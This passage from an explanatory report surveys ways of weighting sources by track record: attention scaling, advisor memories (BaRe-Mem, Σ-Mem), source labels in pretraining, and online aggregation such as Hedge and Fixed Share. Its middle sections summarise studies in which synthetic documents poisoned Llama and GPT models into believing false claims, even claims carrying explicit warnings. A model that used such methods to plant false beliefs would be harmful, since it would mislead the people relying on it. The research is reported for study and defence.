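It then multiplies the model's attention to each word by the score of the document containing that word and adjusts the results so they again add up to 1.

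A model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over the input. To find the ones that matter, the researchers took 100 questions with one false document each. They blocked attention to the false document in one head at a time and measured how much less likely the false answer became. They then changed only the most influential heads. This selection was important because changing all 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B reduced accuracy on one question set from 36.9% to 22.4%.

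Each test question came with four Wikipedia passages and one false article written by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also scored the credibility of all five documents. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| How the scores were used | Qwen1.5 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false article present | 55.3% | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| False article, scores unused | 25.0% | 28.0% | 36.8% |
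| Scores written in the prompt | 29.7% | 20.5% | 49.5% |
| Low-scoring documents removed | 49.5% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Attention scaled by score | 52.1% | 56.2% | 62.2% |

Scaling attention worked best, but removing suspicious documents came within two to five points of it. Writing the scores in the prompt was much less effective and made Llama 2 worse. These are old models, and newer ones may handle written scores better.

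GPT-3.5 produced the scores by judging each text, so this is evidence about how to use weights, not about track records. The false articles may also have been unusually easy to counteract. Deng and colleagues note that some of these articles named the right answer in order to deny it, which gives the model a hint.

The rescaling exaggerates small differences between sources of similar quality. Three documents with scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 would get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. This is fine when one passage is an obvious fake and the rest are good, but most websites with short records should get nearly equal weights.

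### A memory of verified outcomes

*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) bases the weight given to each source on verified outcomes. A central model receives answers from several advisors, which are also language models. Once the correct answer is known, the system records which advisors were right and updates its estimates of their reliability.

The estimates depend on the question. While the central model reads a question and an advisor's answer, it computes internal lists of numbers that represent them. Call these $\psi_q$ for the question and $\psi_c$ for the answer. The system gives the answer from advisor $k$ the score

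$$w_k\cdot\psi_q+w_c\cdot\psi_c+w_0 .$$

The first term is how well this advisor does on questions like this one. The second is how often answers like this one are right, whoever gives them, and the third is a constant. Bayesian regression learns the weights $w$ from past outcomes, coded as +1 for right and −1 for wrong. It produces an expected score $\mu$ and a variance $v$, which is large when there is little relevant evidence. The estimated reliability is

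$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ turns a score into a probability using the normal distribution. With no evidence, $p$ is 50%.

A simple example has one advisor, ignores the content of the questions and answers, and uses a prior that counts as much as one observation. Two right answers raise the estimate from 50% to 72%, and a wrong one then lowers it to 59%. A Beta(1,1) prior would give 75% and 60%, so for short records the method is much like the shrinkage described earlier. The method's advantage is that it can give an advisor a high estimate on maths and a low one on reading questions without anyone sorting the questions into topics.

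For long records, the estimates are too moderate. In the same simplified case, an advisor that is always wrong ends up at 16% and one that is always right at 84%. Feng and colleagues similarly found in practice that advisors whose accuracy was almost zero still had estimates of about 20%. Such numbers can still rank advisors, but they would give the wrong weights in a log-odds vote.

The system uses the estimates to scale attention. It multiplies the raw attention to advisor $k$'s answer by

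$$\left(\frac{p_k}{\max_j p_j}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strong the effect is. With $\gamma=1$, advisors with reliabilities of 80%, 60% and 40% get factors of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Advisors with reliabilities of 20%, 15% and 10% get exactly the same factors, although the central model would probably be better off ignoring all three.

### Deciding whether to take advice

Relative weights tell a model whom to trust more, but not whether anyone is worth trusting. BaRe-Mem therefore has a separate rule for ignoring every advisor. It treats the central model as one more source with a track record and estimates $\kappa$, the probability that the model's own answer is right. It also learns $\rho$, the model's accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and $\delta$, how far its accuracy falls below $\kappa$ when the advice is bad. If $T$ is the highest reliability among the advisors,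 the expected accuracy with advice is

$$A(T)=T\rho+(1-T)(\kappa-\delta).$$

The model uses the advice if $A(T)$ is at least $\kappa$. When good advice helps and bad advice hurts, this means that $T$ has to reach

$$T^*=\frac{\delta}{\rho+\delta-\kappa}.$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 90% and $\delta$ is 20 points. A model that is 50% likely to be right on its own should take advice if the best advisor is at least 33% reliable. If the model is 80% likely to be right, the threshold rises to 67%. This is the same break-even point as Kawada and Kellis's reliability frontier in different notation, but BaRe-Mem estimates it separately for each question.

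The researchers tested the system with six advisors and replaced a growing share of their answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the harder tasks, which covered reasoning, science, general knowledge and language.

| Method | No answers replaced | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Majority vote of the advisors | 64.1% | 24.5% | 1.2% |
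| Unweighted advice | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Weighted advice, no way to ignore it | 75.6% | 69.5% | 54.7% |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |

When the researchers replaced none of the advisors' answers, weighting the advisors accounted for almost all of the gain over unweighted advice. When they replaced every answer, weighting added only 4 points, and letting the system ignore advice added another 14. The system took advice on 90% of questions in the first case and 21% in the second. Even with every answer replaced, all six central models tested were slightly more accurate than they were without advice. Being able to ignore advice helped Ministral-8B the most, which scored 60.6% with that option and 26.0% without it.

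On easier tasks, such as school maths and questions about a supplied passage, bad advice did little damage. Qwen3-14B scored 73.2% with unweighted bad advice and 72.9% without advice, probably because it could often spot the mistakes.

The system doesn't need an outcome for every question. Recording outcomes for about 170 questions, under 1% of the total, gave a clear improvement, and most of the eventual gain came long before the researchers supplied full feedback. But each question in the memory includes marks for all six advisors and the central model, so 170 questions require about 1,200 marked answers.

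### The predecessor, Σ-Mem

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, had described a simpler memory two months earlier. It adds up an advisor's past results, counting +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. Each result counts for more if the old question resembles the new one and for less as it gets older. Written out, the score for advisor $k$ is proportional to

$$\sum_t \gamma^{\,\text{age}_t}\;c_{k,t}\,\cos^2\theta_t ,$$

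where $c_{k,t}$ is the result on question $t$, $\theta_t$ is the angle between the model's representations of the two questions, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes old results fade. BaRe-Mem has no such fading, so a result from the first day counts as much as one from yesterday. That makes its estimates steadier but slower to reflect a change.

Σ-Mem also records which advisors tend to be right or wrong together. Including this information improved accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons, by at most 3.1 points.

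The main test used three advisors with different strengths in maths, retrieval and programming. On some questions that the best advisor had got right, the researchers swapped its answer with a weaker advisor's wrong one, and they varied how often they did this. A central model, Qwen3.5-9B in this table, judged the answers and picked one, with or without help from the memory. In the last two columns, the choice of advisor depends only on past results.

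| Share of possible swaps made | Judge without memory | Judge with memory | Memory alone | Overall success rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 71.8% | 77.4% | 51.4% |
| 50% | 68.9% | 66.0% | 56.2% | 58.2% |
| 70% | 69.7% | 71.4% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| 90% | 71.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 75.2% |

A single success rate per advisor did badly without swaps because each advisor was good at something different. With 90% of the swaps, one advisor became the best at almost everything, and the single rate did about as well as the memory.

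With 50%, the memory made the judge worse, and the same happened with four of the five central models. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory accurately reflected an ambiguous history. That may be true, but users would still have got worse answers. Always choosing the advisor that was best overall would have scored 62.9%, more than either method that relied only on past results. Part of the problem may be that old results lost weight too quickly. The simple success rate discounted them by 10% after every question, so it depended mostly on the last ten or so and was very noisy.

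Σ-Mem has no option to reject every advisor, because the central model only chooses among their answers.

### Prompt, attention, vote or choice of whom to ask

How the Σ-Mem scores were used made little difference to accuracy on about 17,400 questions from six other benchmarks. An unweighted majority vote of the three advisors was right 59.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by score raised this to about 60.9%. Asking only the advisor with the highest score, which needs a third as many answers, gave about 60.7%. Using the scores to adjust a central model's internal state while it judged the answers gave between 59.9% and 61.3%, depending on the model.

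Each place has different practical requirements.

| Where the weight acts | What it requires | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Only the ability to send text | Works with any model, which can set the record against the quality of an argument | The model may give the record too little weight or misread it |
| Attention | Access to the model's internals | Doesn't rely on the model following an instruction | Relative weights can't reject every source |
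| Vote | A separate answer from each source | Anyone can inspect and correct the weights | Can't produce an answer that no source gave |
| Choice of whom to ask | Past results on similar questions | Saves the cost of asking everyone | Misses a good answer from a source with a poor record |

Unlike the attention methods, a log-odds vote can give every advisor zero weight and still produce an answer, if the model's own answer also gets a vote. On a yes-or-no question, six advisors with 50% reliability each have zero weight, so the model's own answer decides the result. BaRe-Mem's attention formula would give all six the maximum factor of 1. Reliability-Aware RAG, which votes with weights estimated from cross-checking, could in principle include the model's own answer in this way.

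When a system can check answers and try again, a track record is useful mainly for deciding which source to ask first. Feng, Huang and Poria tested this on MuSiQue, a set of 2,417 questions that each take several steps to answer. A lead model gave each step to a worker model and tried the next worker if the answer failed an exact check against the dataset. With BaRe-Mem ranking the workers, the system completed between 52% and 55% of the tasks, depending on the lead model. That was 2 to 5 points better than ranking workers by their past success counts and 9 to 11 points better than letting the lead model choose. When the lead model had to check the answers itself, completion was 12 to 14 points lower, a bigger difference than either gain from better ranking.

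### From other models to websites

None of these four projects tested a model on live claims from websites with verified track records. Epistemic Context Learning, Σ-Mem and BaRe-Mem scored other language models on benchmark questions. CrAM used real Wikipedia passages, but combined them with credibility scores and fabricated articles.

A web search may return five sites that the system has never seen, and their claims may go unchecked for months, if not forever. BaRe-Mem could still give a new site an estimate, because the part of its score that depends on an answer's content applies to every source. But that estimate would be based on the text rather than a track record, so a well-written false page might score highly.

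Most of these tests also leave out copying between sources. BaRe-Mem learns a separate set of weights for each advisor and doesn't record which advisors make the same mistakes. If four sites had republished one article, they could all build up good records from the same work, and the model would then give nearly full attention to all four copies of their next shared mistake.

A fair test on the web would freeze each site's track record at a set date, then ask questions whose answers became known only later. It would compare a model using those records with the same model weighting all sites equally and with the model answering without sources. It should also include questions on which every retrieved page is wrong, because weighted advice did worst on those when there was no way to ignore it.

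## Can a model weight what it remembers from training by source?

A system can weight a retrieved page by track record because it can check which site the page came from. When a model answers from memory, there is usually no site to check. Training on the archive's page about the bridge and on the blog's page adjusts the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of which page made which year a more likely answer.

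In a simplified picture, the model gives each year a probability that matches how often the training text mentions it. If the archive, the blog and the directory each appear once, 1933 gets a probability of two thirds. Training has then given the three sites equal weight before anyone asks the question. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that models do settle conflicts in their training data partly by frequency.

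Developers could weight sources before training by choosing documents according to their sources' track records. They could also label each document with its source, so that the model can learn which labels to trust. More ambitiously, they could train the model to name the source of a remembered fact and then look up that source's record.

### Choosing training documents by record

In the simplified picture, 1931 would reach its correct probability of 80% only if the archive's page appeared eight times as often as each of the others. If pages appeared in proportion to their sites' accuracy, the probability of 1931 would be only 43%. Choosing how often to repeat each page therefore takes as much care as choosing the formula for a vote.

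Developers already filter training text, but mostly for quality, not accuracy. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested quality filtering on a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Using a standard classifier to keep the best 70% of a large pool of web text raised the model's average score on ten tests from 55.7% to 56.0%. The gain may be small because the same classifier had already filtered the pool once. The classifier judges text without checking its claims, so the result is little evidence about filtering by track record.

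Poor text can do much more damage when it competes for space in a model's memory. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on made-up biographies. One eighth of the text was useful, with each fact appearing 100 times. The rest was junk drawn from biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of up to 20. With longer training, the factor fell to 3 when each useful fact appeared 300 times and to 1.3 at 1,000 times. Junk that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did no damage.

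However, this experiment classed information as junk because it was rare, not because it was false. By that standard, an accurate archive page about an obscure bridge would be junk, while a myth copied thousands of times would not.

Copying would also be the easiest way to defeat filtering by source. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, on artificial documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model typically began to treat such claims as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well. Removing one unreliable site would therefore do little if enough other sites carried its claims. It would also remove everything the site got right, and a developer who later found that the site had improved would have to retrain the model to include it.

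### Labelling documents with their source

Labels let developers keep all the documents and leave the weighting to the model. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. When each useful fact appeared 300 times, the loss disappeared. Nobody told the models what the marker meant, so they must have learned that the text after it was worth storing.

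*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing a track record. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and further trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random tags, which stood for two sources. The training text also included questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with the definitions under one tag and contradicted those under the other, so they worked like checked outcomes.

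Training then continued on new definitions with the same tags but without any questions or answers. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

The learned trust was sometimes too strong. When the tags were 95% accurate in indicating which definitions were true, the model absorbed false definitions from the better source more than true ones from the worse source, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. On one test, definitions with a completely new tag stuck better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers couldn't explain. The effect also weakened when the model trained on more examples per parameter update. This is a concern for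 large-scale training, which usually uses many per update.

A label can shape what a model learns without being available later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a simple classifier to try to detect which tag an alias's definition had carried, based on the model's internal activity while it answered a question. The classifier failed with the standard word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. So even a model that has learned to favor a source may be unable to report that its answer came from there.

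A model can learn which source labels to trust from their agreement with other text, even without checked outcomes. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B conflicting biographies of made-up people, attributed to different invented newspapers. For some of the people, additional texts supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model then favored that group's version for people with no additional texts. When the additional texts supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

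Li and colleagues also found that the model initially preferred facts written in newspaper style to facts written in novel style in about 64% of comparisons. They reversed this preference by making nine out of ten supporting texts agree with the novels. Labels learned in this way have the same weakness as cross-checking websites, because sites that copy one another would make each other seem reliable.

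Gao and colleagues tested labels on real web text, using models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. They put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out so the models would also work without them. The table shows average scores for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

| Labels during training | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
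| None, but 50% more text | 56.7% |
| Website names | 56.7% |
| A random code for each website | 56.7% |
| Short topics written by another model | 56.6% |
| Only the ending of the address, such as "org" | 56.2% |

Adding website names helped as much as training on 50% more text, but random codes worked just as well, so the gain didn't depend on what the names meant. Gao and colleagues think the model may have learned from the codes which groups of pages were more useful, or the codes may simply have helped it organize the text. The test closest to the question here is TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 35.2% to 38.5% with website names, but more text without labels raised it to 37.8%, so there is little sign that the names had any special benefit for accuracy.

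The labels did let users influence answers later. On a test of common sense, the labelled model scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Addresses that Gao and colleagues made up also improved scores. An address may therefore act as a cue for the kind of text to produce, whether or not the site has a good record.

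Later studies disagree about which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) matched one trained without them on 100 billion, while quality scores and topics gave no noticeable speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topics can help if they are detailed enough, and that labels can also work at the end of a document, where the model has to predict them. A detailed reliability score is therefore a plausible label, although the scores tested measured quality, not past accuracy. Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that they made models worse at working out the hidden features of a text from a short prompt. This could matter for chatbots, because many of the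 questions they receive are short and unlabelled.

The most discouraging evidence comes from larger models. Slocum and colleagues attributed the false claims in their artificial documents to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular, and Llama 3.3 70B accepted the claims equally strongly in each case. They also opened each document with a warning that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false. The warning reduced acceptance only for blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity. The model could easily recognize the documents as false when asked, but this barely affected what it learned from the more plausible ones.

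Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) call this effect Negation Neglect and found it in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Models also learned claims labelled as fiction as if they were true. The researchers argue that a model can learn a claim together with its warning, but that this solution is unstable under further training. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents came from a supposedly unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Even with specific corrections, the models accepted the six false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

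These results don't necessarily contradict the experiments with tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model many examples in which the tag predicted whether a statement was right. Slocum and colleagues gave theirs thousands of documents that repeated one claim, without such examples. A model may learn to use a label only if the label predicts accuracy across the training text, and even then heavy repetition of a claim could outweigh a small effect from the label.

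Models can learn to keep a false claim separate from what they treat as true. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that told it to pretend a claim was true, it didn't accept the claim afterwards. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) proposes a separate module that edits the parameter updates during training so that the model learns a document as, for example, fiction. Weighting by track record would require finer distinctions, because a model should partly believe each claim from a site that is right 60% of the time rather than treat them all as fiction.

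### Recalling a source and then checking its record

If a model could identify the source of a fact it learned in training, software could look up that source's current record and apply a weight when the model answers. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested source identification with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 100,000 artificial documents, each with its own code and a few facts about made-up people. They then used half of the documents to train it to give an answer followed by the code of the supporting document, and tested it on the other half.

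The model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers, so it got both right on about 42% of questions. This required repeating the code after every sentence, which lengthened the training text by about 80%. Putting the code only at the start or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document and not to each fact. A single code worked reasonably well when the model wrote out the rest of the document before giving the code, but this made answers longer. Documents with more facts were harder to cite.

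This test was easier than recalling sources from the web in two ways. The software let the model produce only existing document codes, so it could name the wrong document but couldn't invent one. Each fact also belonged to just one document, whereas a bridge's opening year might appear on hundreds of web pages, many of them copies. But looking up a track record requires only the website, not the exact page, and the website should be easier to recall.

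*Cite Pretrain* (2025) improved the training by using exercises that taught the model to produce a document's content from its name, or its name from its content. This raised the precision and recall of citations by up to 32 percentage points compared with only including the names in the text. Combining remembered citations with retrieved ones also made the system less dependent on good search results.

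A model should give a remembered claim less weight when it may have misidentified the source. Suppose it attributes a date to the archive, which is right 90% of the time. If such attributions are correct 47% of the time and the date otherwise comes from a typical site that is right 60% of the time, the date's reliability is 0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.6, or about 74%. In a yes-or-no vote, the date should then multiply the odds by about 2.9 instead of 9. Even this would be too much if the model tended to attribute any date that seemed plausible to the archive, because it would then be counting its own belief as evidence for that belief.

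A citation can also look right when the model didn't use the cited source. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes what happens when a retrieved page agrees with something the model already remembers. The answer's text looks the same whether it came from the page or from memory. The paper proposes a signal from inside the model that helps show whether the model saw a document in training, but this doesn't prove that the document produced a particular answer.

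A model can name the right source and still rate its reliability wrongly, as Ashkinaze and colleagues found with news sites. Having ordinary software look up the source's track record and calculate the weight would be safer. Such a system could also use a record that changed after training ended, which neither filtering nor labelling allows. But if the software can retrieve the archive's page, it can also read the date there. The recalled source is then most useful for suggesting where to search, and a wrong suggestion only wastes a search instead of giving the answer a false weight.

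## What goes wrong when conditions or sources change?

Suppose a new owner buys the transport archive from the bridge example and fills it with text that nobody checks. The archive was right on 90 of its first 100 checked dates, but now it is right only half the time. After 20 more checked dates, its lifetime record is still 100 out of 120, or 83%. A log-odds vote would therefore multiply the odds of a yes-or-no claim by 5 when the archive supports it, although the correct factor is 1.

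### Four reasons a good record can mislead

The archive's skill declined. Similarly, research teams that forecast COVID-19 well for the US hub in one period often did badly in another.

A track record can also mislead when the questions change. A news site that is right on 95% of routine stories and 55% of breaking ones will be right 91% of the time if nine in ten of its stories are routine. In a week when eight in ten are breaking news, it will be right 63% of the time, although its journalists are as good as ever. Economists faced a similar change in the pandemic, when nobody on the European Central Bank's survey panel had a track record of forecasting lockdowns. According to Su, the squared error of the survey's simple average for euro-area growth stayed below 1.1 in every quarter from late 2016 to the end of 2019. In the second quarter of 2020 it was 250, which means the forecast was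 off by almost 16 percentage points.

A source with a strong record can also do worse later through luck alone, when nothing has changed. If 100 websites are each right 70% of the time and you check 20 claims from each, there is a 97% chance that at least one site gets 18 or more right. On its next 20 claims, that site will get 14 right on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect is weaker but still occurs when the sites differ in reliability. If their reliabilities typically lie about 10 points from an average of 70%, a site that scores 90% on 20 claims is probably right about 80% of the time.

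Nash (2019), in *The Wisdom of a Kalman Crowd*, found that weighting all participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters by past accuracy beat a simple average of their forecasts. But among the ten forecasters with the best records, the simple average did better. Nash's explanation is that these ten were similarly able. If so, the differences between their records were mostly luck, and weighting by them added noise.

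Finally, a source may have been accurate in order to be believed later, when it has something to gain from a false claim.

These failures are hard to tell apart from the record alone, but they need different remedies. If a source has changed, its old results should count for less. If it was merely lucky, they should count for more, because a longer record averages out luck. If the questions have changed, the source needs separate records for different kinds of question. These remedies do little against a source that is waiting for the right moment to deceive.

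### How quickly to forget

The usual way to forget gradually is discounting. Each result counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one after it, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If $x_j$ is 1 when the source was right $j$ claims ago and 0 when it was wrong, the estimated reliability is

$$\hat r=\frac{\sum_j \gamma^{\,j}x_j}{\sum_j \gamma^{\,j}} .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the archive's estimate falls to about 0.55 after 20 claims at its new level of accuracy. But the discounted record never provides more information than $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)=19$ equally weighted claims, no matter how many claims are checked. The estimate's standard error is about 0.11 for a source that is right half the time and 0.07 for one that is right 90% of the time.

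| Discount per claim | Archive's average estimate 20 claims after the drop | Number of claims the record is worth | Standard error if a source stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 19 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 39 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 0.75 | 83 | 0.03 |
| None | 0.83 | 120 | 0.03 |

Fast forgetting therefore makes estimates noisy even when a source's accuracy stays the same. With a discount of 0.9, the estimate for a source that is consistently 90% accurate will vary between about 0.83 and 0.97 most of the time. In a log-odds vote, a report from a source rated 0.83 multiplies the odds by about 5, while one from a source rated 0.97 multiplies them by more than 30.

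A moving window is a cruder method that counts the latest results equally and ignores everything older. A window of 19 claims is as precise as a discount of 0.9, but it drops old results in a different pattern. Ten claims after the archive's decline, the window gives 0.69 on average and the discounted record 0.64. After 19 claims, the window no longer includes any results from the good years, while the discounted record still gives them a little weight.

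Another option is to keep the full record until there is strong evidence of a change, and then start again. A source that is still right 90% of the time would get ten or fewer out of 20 right less than once in 100,000 tries, so the archive's collapse would be obvious. A decline from 90% to 80% would be much harder to spot, because the source would still get about 16 out of 20 right, and an unchanged source would score that low or lower 13% of the time. Someone who tests 1,000 steady websites every month, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, will wrongly reset about ten good records a month.

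### The Kalman filter and the crowd

The right discount depends on how fast sources change. The Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects with noisy sensors, makes this precise. Suppose a source's reliability drifts by a random amount with variance $q$ between claims, and the result of a single claim has variance $s$. After many claims, the filter moves its estimate a fixed fraction $K$ of the way towards each new result, where

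$$\frac{K^2}{1-K}=\frac{q}{s}.$$

This is the same as discounting with $\gamma=1-K$. For a source that is right about 90% of the time, $s$ is 0.09, and a discount of 0.9 makes sense if its reliability typically drifts by 3 percentage points per claim. If it drifts by 1 point per claim, the best discount is about 0.97. Choosing the discount this way requires an estimate of the drift, which takes long records from many sources.

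Nash's Kalman crowd uses a simpler version of the filter that assumes no drift. It adds forecasts to the combination one at a time and weights them by the inverse of each person's average squared error so far. This is the inverse-variance weighting described earlier, without forgetting. Nash tested it on more than 326,000 forecasts of 12 US economic variables, made since 1968. On average, it beat the simple mean, usually by no more than a few percent. The best method first dropped everyone who had made the group's past forecasts worse and then used the filter to weight the rest.

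In data from before the pandemic, Nash found that weighting forecasters by their past contribution to the group beat the simple average for unemployment at all five forecasting horizons. When Su, Guo and Zhang tested a closely related method on the same survey, over a period that included spring 2020, it did far worse than the average.

### Hedge

Discounting requires a guess about how sources will change. Hedge, an algorithm Freund and Schapire published in 1997, has a performance guarantee that holds without any assumption about how the sources or outcomes behave.

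Hedge, a multiplicative weights method, starts every source with a weight of 1. After each question, it multiplies the source's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the source's loss on that question, such as its squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1. The step size $\eta$ controls how much a given loss reduces the weight. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the sources' forecasts.

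The guarantee follows from tracking the sum of all the weights, which starts at $N$ for $N$ sources. Let $L$ be Hedge's total loss after $T$ questions and $L^*$ the total loss of the best source. The sum can't be smaller than the best source's own weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. It also shrinks whenever Hedge loses, and a standard inequality shows that after $T$ questions it is at most $Ne^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$. Putting the two together gives

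$$L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small step size makes the first term large, because Hedge is slow to find the best source. A large one increases the second term, because Hedge overreacts to luck. The best compromise is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives

$$L-L^*\le\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

With 10 sources, this is at most 0.11 per question over 100 questions and 0.01 over 10,000. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the answers to make Hedge perform as badly as possible. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz write in *Meta-inductive Probability Aggregation and Optimal Scoring* that it is the smallest bound achievable in principle.

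Calculating the step size requires knowing the number of questions in advance. Su's version avoids this by gradually reducing the step size, which makes the guarantee three times as loose.

### When the best source changes

Hedge's guarantee compares its loss with that of the best single source over the whole period, which is a weak standard if the best source changes. Suppose one website is right on 500 questions and then wrong on 500, while another does the opposite. Each has a total loss of 500, so Hedge can lose about 500 and still meet its guarantee. It does lose roughly that much, because by the halfway point it has given almost all the weight to the first site, and the second needs nearly 500 more questions to catch up.

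Fixed Share, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, adds one step. After each update, it takes a small share $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among all the sources:

$$w_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,w_i+\frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

Here the weights add up to 1. No source's weight can now fall so low that it takes hundreds of questions to recover. In the example, with settings suited to one change in 1,000 questions, the second website's weight matches the first's about 23 questions after they swap.

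As Remlinger, Alasseur and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Aggregation for Financial Forecasting*, explain, Fixed Share competes with the best sequence of sources instead of the best single one. If the best sequence switches source $m$ times, a well-chosen $\alpha$ and step size keep the extra loss to at most

$$\sqrt{\frac T2\Big[(m+1)\ln N+(T-1)\,H\!\Big(\frac{m}{T-1}\Big)\Big]},\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

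The second term in the brackets accounts for not knowing when the switches will happen. In the example, the bound is 68, compared with the loss of about 500 under Hedge. But the guarantee is weaker when changes are frequent. With 10 sources and three switches, the bound is 0.04 per question over 10,000 questions but 0.34 over 100, which is too loose to be of much use.

Remlinger and colleagues tested a related method that reweighted 13 stock-picking models every month from 1987 to 2016. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was only slightly higher than that of the best single model (2.82 against 2.74), but its worst monthly loss was 7%, compared with 16%. Any mixture of models would provide some of this protection, because the models don't all fail in the same month.

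### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses the same kind of guarantee to argue for relying on track records without assuming that the future will resemble the past. His method, meta-induction, compares each source's average score with the combined forecast's average score. Sources that are ahead get weight in proportion to their lead, and the others get none. For example, if three sources average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the combined forecast averages 0.75, the first two sources lead by 0.15 and 0.05, so they get 75% and 25% of the weight, and the third gets none. If no source is ahead, they all get equal weight.

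The basic version guarantees that the combination's average score is within $\sqrt{N/T}$ of the best source's, for $N$ sources and $T$ questions. With 10 sources, this bound is 0.32 after 100 questions and 0.03 after 10,000. It is about three times as loose as Hedge's, but the rule has no step size to choose.

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz show that when a question has several possible answers, weighting a source separately on each answer by its record on that answer can produce probabilities that don't add up to 1. Suppose one source has a perfect record on whether party A will win an election, and another has a perfect record on party B. If the first now gives A 100% and the second gives B 100%, the combination gives both parties 100%. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 can destroy the guarantee. Their solution is to average each source's score over all the possible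 answers and give it a single weight, which keeps the guarantee but ignores what each source is especially good at.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees ensure only that the result is close to that of the best source, so they help little if every source is wrong. In the second quarter of 2020, Hedge had a squared error of 250.15 on the European survey, compared with 250.34 for the simple average. The forecasters' errors were almost perfectly correlated, so there was no better source to give more weight.

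The guarantees can also be too loose to be useful. Su applied a version of Hedge to 21 groups of forecasters over 16 quarters. Even in the most favorable case, his formula allows it to do worse than the best group by 1.3 times the largest squared error of any group in the period. Any weighted average of the groups' forecasts would meet that bound. A method can still work when its guarantee is useless, and here the actual gap was only 0.46 per quarter, with an average squared error of about 19.

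Late answers weaken the guarantee further. In Su's data, forecasters make their next forecast before they learn how the last one turned out, so his algorithm alternates between two sets of weights, which loosens the guarantee by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The same approach would need 100 sets of weights if 99 other questions arrived before each answer. The guarantee would then be 10 times looser, so 10,000 questions would provide no more assurance than 100 questions with immediate answers.

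Some claims are never verified. If people check a random sample of a website's claims, the results help estimate how accurate the rest are. If they check only claims that are suspicious or easy to look up, the record may misrepresent the site's other claims, no matter how long it gets. Missing forecasts are easier to deal with. Remlinger and colleagues mention a method that replaces each missing forecast with the combined forecast, so that a source neither gains nor loses by being absent.

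The standard guarantee also assumes that every question matters equally. Suppose 99 questions have a stake of 1 and one has a stake of 100. For 10 sources, the same derivation allows an extra loss of about 108 out of a total stake of 199, even if Hedge is given the stakes in advance.

### Language models that rely on records

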